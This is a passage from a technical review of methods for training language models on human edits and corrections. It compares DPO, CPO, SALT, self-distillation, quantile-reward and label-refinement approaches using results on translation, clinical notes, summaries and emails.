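These are XCOMET scores for translation into English. CPO on the human translations made the model clearly worse than before, although SFT on the same texts did no harm. chrF, which measures overlap with human references, also fell, from 58.5 to 48.8, so the lower scores can't be explained by an XCOMET bias against human wording. So the contrastive loss did real harm when applied to human text, and poor labels are an unlikely cause.

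CPO's loss function may have contributed. It has no reference policy, so the starting weight on each pair depends on how probable the two texts are, rather than being fixed at 0.5. If the rejected translation begins 40 units of log-probability ahead and $\beta$ is 0.1, the weight is 0.98. CPO therefore gives the most weight to pairs in which the human text is furthest below the model's in probability. GPT-4's translations also came from outside ALMA but did much less damage, perhaps because they were more probable under ALMA, though Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues didn't measure this.

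The same team also built pairs entirely from ALMA's own samples, ranked by XCOMET score. CPO on these pairs raised the score to 89.35, close to the 89.95 it reached with mixed pairs, which were made from the best and worst of the human, GPT-4 and ALMA translations. The mixed pairs lowered chrF in translation out of English, and the own-sample pairs avoided most of that drop. An edited translation probably falls between these cases, because it keeps part of a machine draft, but that draft may not resemble the current model's output.

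Human translations can also be worse than the model's. Xu and colleagues used two evaluation models to compare ALMA's translations with professional reference translations. For translation into English, one scored ALMA's version higher in 73% of cases and the other in 60%. For translation out of English, the figures were 42% and 35%. But *LocQE* (2026) describes an internal company study in which judges preferred the final human translation in 61% of comparisons and the machine output in 14%. An edit's age is therefore a poor guide to whether it is stale, and the only way to tell is to compare it with the current model's translation.

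The two problems call for nearly opposite training. When edits are good but unfamiliar, running SFT first makes them more likely, as it did in Russian. When edits are worse than the model's own translations, they should not be made more likely, so StalePO lowers the probability of both texts. Dhaipule and colleagues warn against using StalePO on edits that are better than the model's translations throughout, and note that the model can learn nothing from it if the edits are worse in every respect. The right method can also change during training. Tower's German translations scored below the human edits before training and above them afterwards, so a second round on the same pairs would have needed a different loss.

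## What happened when edited summaries and drafts were used as preference pairs?

The main translation experiments trained models on edits of other systems' drafts. Researchers working on summaries and emails have also trained models on edits of the models' own drafts, where stale data can't explain a poor result. In one such experiment, DPO made the model worse.

### Clinical notes and the SALT loss

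*Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj, 2023) used notes from a system that turns conversations between doctors and patients into short clinical notes. Doctors and their scribes corrected the notes as part of their ordinary work. In one case, the system wrote "chest pain" for a patient who no longer reported any, and the editor changed it to "Denies chest pain." The training set contained 1,279 of these notes from seven physicians. Editors had changed only about 6% of the tokens on average.

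Their method, *sequence alignment (un)likelihood training* (SALT), lines up the two texts and sorts the tokens into those the editor kept, added or removed. Training makes kept and added tokens more likely and removed tokens less likely. The signs in the printed formulas are inconsistent, but with equal weights these aims amount to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SALT}} = -\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{kept, added}} \log p_t \;-\; \sum_{t\,\in\,\text{removed}} \log(1 - p_t),$$

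where $p_t$ is the model's probability for token $t$ after the words that precede it. Kept tokens count twice, once in each text. DPO raises a copied word after the editor's opening and lowers it after the original one, while SALT raises it in both places, so the loss never pushes directly against words the editor approved.

SALT's penalty on removed tokens also shrinks as those tokens become less likely. Its push on a token's logit equals the token's probability, so the push falls from 0.5 to 0.01 when the probability does. In DPO, the corresponding push grows as the token becomes rarer, setting aside the weight on the whole pair. SALT therefore pushes only weakly on text the model no longer writes, which is where Ren's squeezing effect is strongest.

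The edits corrected drafts written by T5-small, the model behind the system. Adding the penalty to SFT on these edits raised T5-small's ROUGE-1 score, which measures words shared with the edited notes, from 57.8 to 58.4, though the 95% confidence intervals overlap. For the larger T5-large, which had not written the drafts, the penalty lowered the score from 64.3 to 63.5. Both differences are small, but they are in the expected direction if a model gains less from unlearning another model's mistakes.

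SFT on the edits also made T5-small worse on its original kind of data, which came from shorter conversations with human transcripts. Its ROUGE-1 score on that data fell from 36.1 to 34.3. Mixing in old examples and applying SALT to both kinds of data raised it to 36.3.

For the comparison with DPO, Yao and colleagues switched to GPT-2 (117 million parameters) because the available DPO software didn't support T5. Neither text in a pair came from GPT-2. The table's first results column gives the share of test pairs in which the edit gained more than the original during training. METEOR is another measure of overlap with the edited notes.

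| Training | Edit gained more, % | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the edits | 36.8 | 38.1 | 20.3 | 29.2 |
| SALT | 59.1 | 39.4 | 21.5 | 32.0 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 48.4 | 37.9 | 21.0 | 30.1 |
| DPO, β = 0.5 | 53.2 | 37.2 | 19.1 | 29.1 |

The paper describes DPO as better than SFT, but the numbers show them roughly level at $\beta = 0.1$ and DPO slightly behind at 0.5. SALT did better than both. There is no score for GPT-2 before this training, so the experiment can't show whether DPO did any harm. DPO also did poorly at its own objective, since the edit gained more than the original in only about half the pairs. (Any notes that the editors left unchanged would count as failures here.)

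*SYNFAC-EDIT* (Mishra, Yao and colleagues, 2024) later found gains from DPO on edited clinical summaries. The experiment used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in place of clinicians, both to improve a smaller model's summaries and to insert errors into good ones. DPO raised a factuality score by 1.35% for Llama 2 7B and by 2.93% for a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, while SALT raised it by 2.04% and 4.64%. The models improved even though the edits were noisy. A doctor and two medical students checked ten samples and judged that only 43% of GPT-4's instructions for improving a summary helped its factual accuracy.

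### Three signals in one edit

Misra and colleagues treat an edit as three kinds of feedback at once. If a user changes a draft email $y$ into $y'$, the new text is a *demonstration* that can be used for SFT. The user's choice of $y'$ over $y$ is a *preference* that can be used for DPO. The number of words the user changed is a *cost*, which reinforcement learning can try to reduce.

Let $c(x,y)$ be the average cost of editing answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The objective is the usual one in preference training, with $-c$ as the reward, and $\pi^*$ is again the policy that maximizes it. Three theorems bound the *excess*, the amount by which a trained policy falls short of $\pi^*$ on this objective. They hold with probability at least $1-\delta$ and assume that the set of policies considered, $\Pi$, contains $\pi^*$. The bounds below omit constant factors.

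**Supervised fine-tuning.** SFT learns the distribution of edited texts. This may differ from $\pi^*$, because users can stop before the text is ideal. Let $\gamma$ be the lowest probability, over all drafts, that one edit produces the best answer. Let $D$ be the total variation distance between $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi^*$, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. With about $\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/\epsilon^2$ edits,

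$$\text{excess} \;\lesssim\; \epsilon + (1-\gamma)\,D .$$

(The theorem also includes a similar second expression and takes the smaller of the two.) More data reduces $\epsilon$ but leaves the other term unchanged. If $D$ is 0.8, that term is 0.08 for a user with $\gamma = 0.9$ and 0.72 for a user with $\gamma = 0.1$. A trainer can reduce that term by repeating the cycle, with the newly trained model writing the next drafts, because each round of editing multiplies the distance to $\pi^*$ by at most $1-\gamma$.

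The bound is hard to apply to real text. A person could word a 100-word email in so many acceptable ways that the chance of producing one particular best string is close to zero, so the bound guarantees almost no improvement. It is more useful as a prediction that SFT will do better with thorough edits than with partial ones.

**DPO.** The DPO bound has no such leftover term, and the excess falls below $\epsilon$ once the number of edits reaches about

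$$\frac{C\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{\beta^2\,\sigma'(V)^2\,\epsilon^2}.$$

The constant $C$ measures coverage. It is large if a policy can look accurate on the training pairs and still be badly wrong about answers it would generate itself. $V$ is the largest margin that any policy in $\Pi$ can reach, and $\sigma'$ is the slope of the sigmoid function. The slope is 0.249 at a margin of 0.1 but only 0.018 at a margin of 4, where the distant correction in the earlier worked example overtakes the original. Because the formula squares the slope, the second case requires about 200 times as much data. DPO can therefore learn distant corrections under the theorem, but the amount of data required rises steeply with the margin because the sigmoid flattens, which is also why gradients saturate.

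**Reinforcement learning.** This method fits a function that predicts the editing cost, then trains the policy against a pessimistic version of it. Its data requirement is about

$$\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta) + C_*^2\, d\,\log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}, \qquad C_*^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{2}\right].$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of possible cost functions, and $d$ measures its complexity, roughly the number of examples needed before the remaining costs become predictable. If $\pi^*$ always gives an answer that the reference policy gives 1% of the time, $C_*^2$ is 100. If the reference probability is $e^{-60}$, $C_*^2$ is about $10^{26}$. Reinforcement learning therefore suits problems where the cost function is simple and the model already sometimes produces the ideal answer. Misra and colleagues left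 it out of their experiments because the pessimistic cost is impractical to compute.

### The balance assumption

The bounds for SFT and DPO also depend on the assumption about editors mentioned earlier, which links edits to the Bradley–Terry model. In symbols, it is the *balance equation*

$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)} .$$

The same two texts can enter the data in two ways: the model writes $y$ and the user turns it into $y'$, or the reverse. The probability that $y'$ is the preferred text is the first route's share of the total:

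$$P(y' \succ y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,q(y' \mid y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,q(y' \mid y) + \pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\,q(y \mid y')} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{c(y) - c(y')}{\beta}\right),$$

with the prompt $x$ omitted. The second step uses the balance equation and the formula for $\pi^*$. The randomness in the Bradley–Terry model then stands for edits in the wrong direction, which are conceivable in matters of taste, where one user shortens what another expands, though hardly in factual corrections.

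Misra and colleagues give only one example of a user who satisfies the assumption, and it has a further problem. This user chooses among $N$ answers with fixed probabilities, whatever the draft was, which amounts to rewriting from scratch. By the balance equation, the edits must then be samples from $\pi^*$ itself.

The proof of the DPO bound also relies on this special case, because it treats each edited pair as if it were one answer from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and an independent one from $\pi^*$. But if edits were samples from the ideal policy, SFT could learn that policy from them with no leftover error, and DPO would lose its theoretical advantage. A version for real edits would have to measure coverage on pairs that differ in only a few words, where $C$ could be much larger. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that DPO works well with partial edits.

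### Thorough and partial edits

The experiment used two tasks, summarising documents and writing emails from notes, from *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024). The simulated user has hidden preferences that depend on the kind of document. In the original version, for example, the user wants Wikipedia pages summarised as bullet points and news articles as stories for young children. The model isn't told which kind of document it has received and must work that out from the text.

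Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 20,000 summaries and 10,000 emails, and another language model, Qwen 3 32B, played the user and edited them. A thorough user applied every relevant preference, while a partial user applied a random selection. Misra and colleagues trained separate models on each kind of edit, then tested them all on 200 new documents with a thorough user. The table gives the amount of editing, measured in word changes per word of the model's answer. The first figure is for Qwen as the test user, and the second is for Llama 3.3 70B.

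| Training | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 / 0.85 | 0.94 / 0.86 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.49 / 0.42 |
| SFT | 0.54 / 0.49 | 0.93 / 0.77 | 0.42 / 0.34 | 0.45 / 0.39 |
| DPO | 1.08 / 0.97 | 0.83 / 0.78 | 0.34 / 0.30 | 0.34 / 0.30 |
| DPO and SFT losses together | 0.21 / 0.18 | 0.36 / 0.26 | 0.34 / 0.24 | 0.49 / 0.40 |
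| Switching between the trained models | 0.28 / 0.25 | 0.44 / 0.34 | 0.42 / 0.31 | 0.37 / 0.34 |

DPO on thorough edits of summaries made the model worse with both test users, raising the cost by 0.13 and 0.12. These increases are larger than the variation between the three DPO runs, which had standard deviations of 0.06 and 0.03. The edits were fresh, so staleness was not the cause. Adding an SFT term to the loss reduced the cost to 0.21, far below the 0.54 with SFT alone. The contrast between draft and edit was therefore useful, but DPO needed the SFT term to benefit from it.

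As the theory predicts, SFT did much worse on summaries when it trained on partial edits rather than thorough ones, and slightly worse on emails. There is weaker evidence that DPO handles partial edits better than SFT does. DPO beat SFT on emails, but it did so with thorough edits as well. On summaries with partial edits, DPO beat SFT when Qwen was the test user, though SFT's results varied widely between runs in that case. The two methods were level when Llama was the test user. DPO also did worse with thorough summary edits than with partial ones, which the theory doesn't explain.

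The size of the edits may explain this. The untrained model wrote the training drafts and Qwen edited them, so that model's scores with Qwen also show how much the thorough user typically changed. Summaries had 0.95 changes per word of the draft, and emails had 0.51. The edited summaries were close to complete rewrites, whereas clinicians changed only 6% of tokens in the notes studied by Yao and colleagues. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues likewise got worse results from DPO when the chosen answers were unrelated texts than when they were revisions. A plain summary and a children's story based on it differ in almost everything, so they are closer to unrelated texts. Misra and colleagues didn't report how the probabilities of the edits changed, so it's unclear whether likelihood displacement contributed.

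The switching method keeps all the trained models and chooses which one answers next based on how much editing their answers have needed so far in the test. It tries each model once, then favours those that have needed little editing on average, while still sampling models it has tried less often. Misra and colleagues recommend it because it had the smallest worst-case shortfall: in all four settings, it came within 0.159 of the best method. The combined loss was almost the same, with a worst-case shortfall of 0.161.

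### Repeated text and short answers

Models trained with DPO tended to repeat text until they reached the 1,000-token limit, whatever settings Misra and colleagues tried. Models trained with the combined loss had the same problem. To make the results usable, they cut off every model's answer once it began repeating a 200-character stretch. Yang and colleagues saw similar repetition in image descriptions.

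The combined loss's low edit rates depend partly on this trimming. If a 100-word answer needs 21 changes, its edit rate is 0.21. If the model then adds 300 repeated words, the user must delete those too, which raises the rate to 321/400, or 0.80. To get the same benefit, a developer would have to trim the output in the same way or prevent the repetition during training.

However, repetition can't fully explain why DPO scored above 1. The number of word changes between two texts never exceeds the length of the longer one, so dividing it by the length of the model's answer can give more than 1 only if the edited version is longer than the answer. Some of the DPO model's summaries must therefore have been shorter than the user wanted, either as written or after trimming. These summaries weigh heavily in the average, since expanding one from 20 words to 60 gives a score of at least 2. A few very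 short summaries could have produced much of the increase from 0.95 to 1.08.

The choice of training settings may also have put DPO at a disadvantage. Misra and colleagues picked the settings that gave the highest probability to 200 held-out edits. SFT directly trains a model to make edits more likely, but DPO can improve a model while making them less likely, as IPO did for German translations in Berger and colleagues' work. DPO might have done better if the settings had been chosen by how much editing the outputs needed. The experiment also did not test SFT followed by DPO, which worked well in translation.

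### What a simulated user can and cannot show

With a simulated user, researchers know the hidden preferences and can vary how thorough the edits are while keeping everything else the same. They can also have the simulated user edit every answer from every trained model. This avoids a weakness of the clinical and translation studies, which often scored a new model by how closely its answers matched edits of an old model's answers.

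But a language model may not edit as people do. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-4, when asked directly to edit a draft, always changed something, even if the draft already met the user's preferences, so they had it first decide whether any edit was needed. Misra and colleagues leave tests with people to future work. The probability that Llama gives to Qwen's wording is also weak evidence of the probability it would give to a person's.

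The preferences in these tasks mostly concern format and tone, and the edit cost counts words regardless of their importance. One wrong digit in a dose in a clinical note would add less to the edit cost than an unsuitable greeting in an email. The trained model's mistakes are also often stylistic. In one case, the model trained with the combined loss apparently misjudged the kind of document and wrote questions and answers for a user who wanted foreshadowing and emojis.

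Real editors also disagree and overlook errors. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), a study of replies to patients' messages, reports that preferences vary significantly between clinicians. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) observed nine eye doctors answering 144 questions about cataract surgery, some by editing a model's drafts. The doctors sometimes trusted the drafts too readily. One of their most common edits was adapting a general answer to local practice, which requires knowledge the model may not have.

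Edits that draw on knowledge the model lacks cause a problem even for SFT. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined notes from 30,000 patient visits that an AI product had drafted and clinicians had edited. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contain at least one change that the model's input doesn't support, such as a test result the doctor knew from elsewhere. The change may be correct and naturally worded, but training a model to reproduce it teaches the model to invent test results.

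They tested this on hospital discharge summaries. Real edits of this kind are not public, so they had GPT-5.5 revise drafts from three small models to match the content and style of summaries written by the patients' own clinicians. SFT on these edits brought the models closer to the clinicians' summaries on several measures, but it also made them add more unsupported content. Removing the unsupported and purely personal edits before training kept much of the improvement and largely prevented the unsupported additions. The simulated user in Misra and colleagues' work is given only the document, the draft and a list of preferences, so it has no outside knowledge to add.

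## How can corrections be used so that the model learns from them?

A trainer can move the model towards a correction it would rarely write, or have the model restate the correction in words it is more likely to use. The trainer can also keep the correction out of the policy's training data and use it only to judge what the model writes. These approaches address different causes of failure, and fixing one cause can make another worse.

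### Supervised training first

SFT on the corrections mainly addresses saturation, because its loss has no pair weight to shrink. The resulting model can then serve as the reference policy for DPO, as in OPA-DPO, so that DPO starts with a smaller gap between the model and the corrections. Adding an SFT term to the preference loss doesn't reset the reference, but it keeps raising the correction's probability after the pair's weight has shrunk to almost nothing, and it works against likelihood displacement.

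In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) varied prior SFT and the source of the answers separately. They started from two models that had already had SFT but no preference training. The outside pairs came from two public datasets, Magpie-Air and UltraFeedback. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a stronger model than either starting model, wrote the Magpie-Air answers. The UltraFeedback answers are worse than the starting models' own. For own pairs, the model answered each prompt six times and a reward model picked the best and worst answers. Some runs began with a round of SFT on the dataset's chosen answers. The table gives the reward model's average score for the trained model's answers to new prompts, multiplied by 1,000.

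| Model and dataset | Start | SFT only | DPO, outside pairs | SFT, then DPO, outside pairs | DPO, own pairs | SFT, then DPO, own pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 152 | 165 | 190 | 194 | 176 | 190 |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 160 | 163 | 178 | 190 | 182 | 189 |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 129 | 122 | 145 | 144 | 149 | 145 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 135 | 126 | 138 | 142 | 148 | 148 |

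Running SFT on the better answers in Magpie-Air before DPO improved the DPO result in all four comparisons. Mistral learned less from outside pairs than from its own samples when DPO was run without SFT, but about equally well from both when SFT came first.

With UltraFeedback, SFT alone lowered both models' length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, from 18.1% to 9.8% for Llama and from 27.2% to 13.4% for Mistral. DPO more than made up for this drop, but prior SFT improved its result in only one of four comparisons, Mistral on outside pairs. There, making the pairs more familiar apparently helped more than imitating poor answers hurt.

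The experiment therefore supports SFT on corrections that are better than the model's usual output, and shows how SFT on stale corrections backfires. The evidence is indirect because the outside answers were complete texts written by other models, not edits. Also, each DPO score is the best of nine combinations of settings, and the reward model that scored the answers had labelled most of the pairs.

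SFT can also damage a model's reasoning. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but an editor usually corrects only the final answer. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained a reasoning model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, on answers to medical questions that came without any reasoning. SFT shortened the model's average output from 4,612 tokens to 3,273 and lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%.

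### Restating the correction in the model's own words

A trainer can put the editor's text in the prompt and have the model answer again, instead of training on that text directly. The new answer may keep the fix but express it in words the model is likely to produce, which reduces the distribution shift. The trainer then discards answers that lack the fix and uses the rest for SFT, or pairs them with the original answer for DPO. Shenfeld and colleagues cite 2024 work by Yang and others (not the group behind OPA-DPO) for SFT on such answers. InCo-DPO applied a similar idea to preference pairs when Gemma rewrote Qwen's answers.

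Shenfeld and colleagues go further with *self-distillation fine-tuning* (SDFT), which uses the same model in two roles. The *student* receives only the prompt $x$. The *teacher* also receives a demonstration $c$, a good answer to that prompt, with an instruction to answer in its own way. Training repeats three steps:

1. The student answers the prompt.
2. For every position in that answer, the teacher computes its own probabilities for the next token, given the demonstration and the student's words so far.
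3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

In symbols, for an answer $y$ that the student has sampled, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x, c, y_{<t})\big).$$

(In practice, the opposite order of the two distributions gave the best results.) Because the student writes the prefixes, this method also deals with covariate shift. Unlike an ordinary correction, the teacher indicates what to write next even after a mistake that an editor would have deleted.

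The method works only if the teacher is better than the student and close to it. On a task that involved choosing the right software tool, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42% of the problems as the student, without a demonstration, and all of them as the teacher, with one. The demonstration contained the right answer, so the perfect score could reflect copying, but the reasoning was valid in all 50 outputs the researchers inspected. The teacher was also closer to the original model than a model trained with SFT on the same demonstrations, with a KL divergence of 0.68 compared with 1.26.

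The student learned more from SDFT than from SFT. After training on facts about natural disasters in 2025, the SDFT model gave fully correct answers to 89% of direct questions, compared with 80% for the SFT model. On questions that used the facts only indirectly, the figures were 98% and 80%. On the medical questions where SFT had harmed Olmo, SDFT raised its accuracy to 43.7% and kept most of the length of its reasoning.

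Training on a fixed set of the teacher's answers gives only part of this gain. In the tool task, it worked better than ordinary SFT but not as well as SDFT.

#### Using a comment instead of a rewrite

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use nearly the same procedure with feedback in place of a demonstration. In their example, a user asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to $n$. Qwen3-8B writes one that includes $n$, and the feedback is "Don't include n." With this comment in the prompt, the model recomputes the probability of each token in its earlier attempt. For each possible next token $v$, the training signal is

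$$A_t(v) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $f$ is the feedback. It is close to zero for most of the attempt and clearly negative where the error occurs. The comment therefore locates the mistake much as an edit does, although nobody has written a corrected function.

On a set of programming problems with error messages as feedback, self-distillation reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for a strong version of *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which gives each answer a single score. GRPO doesn't use all the information in the error messages, so part of the gain may come from better feedback. But self-distillation still led on science and tool problems without such messages, where the model's own successful attempts served as feedback. It averaged 70.2% there, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. GRPO did better after five hours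 of training on biology questions, where Qwen3-8B scored 59.9% with GRPO and 56.8% with self-distillation.

#### Costs and limits

Neither Shenfeld et al. nor Hübotter et al. tested human corrections, and Shenfeld et al. leave noisy demonstrations and user conversations to future work. SDFT needs about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and takes about four times as long. The method of Hübotter et al. takes only a little longer than GRPO, because GRPO already samples answers during training and the method only adds rescoring.

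Both methods depend on the model's ability to use its prompt. On science questions, SDFT scored lower than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, but 4 points higher at 7 billion parameters and 7 points higher at 14 billion. The student can also pick up phrases such as "Following the example", which make no sense without the demonstration. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss largely prevented this. SDFT also did not work well for changing a model's whole manner of writing, such as teaching it to reason step by step. It may therefore suit small factual corrections better than rewrites in a new style.

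Restating a correction does not check its content. If an edit draws on knowledge the model lacks, the teacher will repeat that knowledge, so the filter that Jeong and colleagues applied to edited clinical notes would still be needed.

### Judging the model's own samples

Trainers can also fit a reward model to the corrected pairs, so that it scores edits above originals. The policy then writes several answers to each prompt, and the reward model scores them. DPO can use the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as a pair, or PPO can use the scores directly. Either way, the policy trains only on text it wrote, which avoids teaching it wording it would almost never produce. A separate reward model also provides the protection against infinite rewards that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues describe.

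However, the distribution shift now affects the reward model. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) analyses the usual case, where both answers in each labelled pair come from the starting policy. As training proceeds, the policy writes texts unlike those pairs, and the reward model's scores keep rising while human-judged quality levels off or falls. More labelled data of the same kind won't necessarily solve this. If the reward model can't represent human preferences perfectly, it will fit them best on the old texts, and the best fit for the new texts may be different.

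Their remedy is to retrain the reward model on the same pairs with new weights. If $\pi_1$ is the starting policy and $\pi_i$ the current one, a pair's weight is

$$w = \frac{\pi_i(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_i(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_1(y_l \mid x)}.$$

Training can give more weight to pairs of answers that have become more likely under the current policy. This requires no new answers or labels, but the weights can vary enormously. If each token in a 200-token answer becomes 2% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 50 times as likely, and a pair of such answers has a weight of about 2,700. Shrinking the weights towards 1 reduces this variation but adds some bias. Retraining after every policy update would take too much computation, so Ackermann and colleagues retrain in stages. They report better results than PPO and DPO on summarisation and chat.

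Corrected pairs don't fit the formula, because the starting policy did not generate the edited answer. The denominator should contain the probability that the editor would produce that text, which is unknown. The shift also exists before the policy's first update, because the reward model has learned to compare an edited text with an unedited one and must now compare two unedited texts. If it has mainly learned to recognise an editor's style, its scores for the policy's samples won't measure quality well.

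#### Deciding whether a correction is good enough

A reward model can also show whether the correction itself deserves to become more likely. DPO can't do this, because it uses only the order within a pair. The quantile reward policy optimization (QRPO) of Matrenok and colleagues instead gives each answer a *quantile reward* $R_q$, the share of the reference model's own answers that score no higher. An answer better than 95% of them has a quantile reward of 0.95. The loss then pulls the change in the answer's log-probability towards

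$$\frac{R_q}{\beta} - \log Z, \qquad Z = \beta\big(e^{1/\beta} - 1\big).$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, this target is positive only if $R_q$ exceeds about 0.77. A correction with $R_q = 0.95$ should gain 1.8 units of log-probability, while one with $R_q = 0.5$ should lose 2.7, even though the editor meant it to improve on the original. QRPO could therefore use a mix of good and stale corrections without a separate loss for each kind.

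It would do little to make a distant correction likely, though. The quantile reward can't exceed 1, so an answer's probability can rise by a factor of at most $1/\beta$, or ten at $\beta = 0.1$. A tenfold increase makes no practical difference to an answer with a log-probability of −60. The support argument's assumption of bounded rewards does hold here.

The experiments partly fit this. Llama trained with QRPO on Magpie-Air learned more from its own samples at $\beta = 0.1$ and more from the stronger outside answers at $\beta = 0.003$. Matrenok and colleagues warn that models trained with very small $\beta$ improved quickly and later deteriorated sharply. Llama's AlpacaEval win rate on UltraFeedback was 49.8% with QRPO and 39.4% with DPO, but Mistral's was 38.8% with both.

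### Weighting pairs by their probability

Zhou and colleagues proposed weighted preference optimization (WPO) in 2024. It keeps the DPO loss but multiplies each pair's contribution by the probability of its answers under the current policy. Pairs that the model might have written then have the most influence on training, so training on a fixed data set is more like training on fresh samples from the model. The weighting adds very little computation because DPO already computes the probabilities.

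Ackermann and colleagues object that a proper correction for distribution shift must also divide by the text's probability under its source. Without that step, the weights are exact only if the source was equally likely to produce every possible text. Their own method also outperformed WPO in their experiments.

A more basic problem with the weights is that they reduce the influence of unlikely text, and a human correction is often unlikely because it contains something new. With raw probabilities, the distant correction in the earlier example would get $e^{-40}$ times the weight of an equally long answer with the original's probability, which would effectively delete it. An average over tokens, such as the consistency weight in InCo-DPO, reduces the influence much less. WPO can limit the damage from outside pairs that differ from the model's text for no good reason, but it doesn't help the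 model learn a surprising correction.

### Collecting new corrections for each model

If the DAgger method of Ross and colleagues were applied to whole texts, editors would correct the current model's drafts, and the trainer would add these corrections to all the earlier ones before training the next model. The new rejected answers would then come from the current model, and the editors would work on mistakes it still makes. Keeping the old corrections suits SFT as long as they are still good. It suits a preference loss less well, because the old drafts may contain errors that the new model no longer makes.

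Repeated rounds also make distant answers easier to reach. Matrenok and colleagues show this by using the optimal policy from one round as the reference for the next:

$$\pi_{(2)} \;\propto\; \pi_{(1)}\,e^{r/\beta} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{2r/\beta}.$$

If every round reaches its optimum and the reward stays the same, $N$ rounds give the same result as a single round with $\beta/N$. The distant correction in the earlier example needs a margin of 4 in a single round, but only 1 in each of four rounds that close a quarter of the gap, so the weight never falls below 0.27. The model also writes new samples between rounds, so the trainer can notice if probability has moved to bad answers.

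The main drawback is that every round requires human work. Later rounds can also erase what earlier ones taught. When Shenfeld and colleagues used SFT to train one model on three tasks in succession, its performance on each task dropped once training on the next began. With SDFT, the model kept all three skills.

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a large-scale use of edits. Annotators chose the better of two answers and could then edit it. The edited answer ranked above the chosen one, which ranked above the rejected one. Training therefore doesn't depend on the edits alone, because it also uses a comparison between two model-written answers. The editor also starts from the better draft, which should leave less to change. According to Matrenok and colleagues, Meta ran several rounds of DPO at $\beta = 0.1$ and updated the reference model and its samples each time. Because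 Meta combined these methods, the recipe's success doesn't show how much the edits contributed.

Amazon and Cohere, by contrast, had to work with old edits and machine-made ones.

### Repairing the training answers

When some corrections are good and others are worse than the model's own answers, a trainer can replace the bad ones and use SFT alone. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, propose a procedure for flawed human demonstrations that would apply to stale corrections too:

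1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and train a separate model on each.
2. Have each model answer the prompts from the other half, so that it can't repeat errors it has memorised.
3. Ask a judge to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
4. Replace the demonstration if the judge prefers the new answer, starting with the most confident judgments and changing at most a set share of the data (15% in most experiments).
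5. Train a new model from the original base model on the repaired data, and repeat.

In four experiments on mathematics, database queries and safe instruction-following, a smaller model stood in for an unreliable human, writing the demonstrations and judging the answers. Label refinement improved the larger model more than DPO did in all four, and DPO often improved it little or not at all. With unreliable judgments, DPO needed a large $\beta$ to avoid learning the judge's mistakes, but a large $\beta$ also kept the model from correcting errors it had learned during SFT. With perfect judgments, smaller values of $\beta$ worked better. A corrected output is usually better than the original, so this trade-off should be less severe for corrections.

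Ye and colleagues also ran a test with human workers, who had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations and up to a minute for each comparison. One worker had described a "random forest" as a type of woodland, and another replaced that description with the model's explanation of the machine-learning method. After two rounds, label refinement had improved the model more than DPO had. The workers chose fewer of the model's answers in the second round, so the gains may diminish.

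The comparisons are essential, because replacing demonstrations without them made the model worse. Ye and colleagues argue that the data will improve as long as the judge is right more than half the time. This holds only if the new answers are correct at least as often as the old ones. Suppose 90% of the corrections and 60% of the model's new answers are right, independently of each other. In 36% of cases only the correction is right, and in 6% only the new answer is. A judge who errs equally often in both cases must be right more than about 86% of the time for the swaps to help. Replacing demonstrations only when the judge is most confident lowers the risk of making the data worse.

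Each round requires a new set of comparisons and three training runs. The procedure also discards the information in the rejected drafts, although using that information improved results beyond SFT in several of the experiments on image descriptions and translations.

### One correction under three treatments

In the dog photograph, the model wrote "There are also two people in the room" and the editor changed this to "There is nobody else in the room". Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that the original description has a log-probability of −20, the corrected one has −60, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Plain DPO would reduce the pair's weight to 0.018 by the time the corrected description became as likely as the original.

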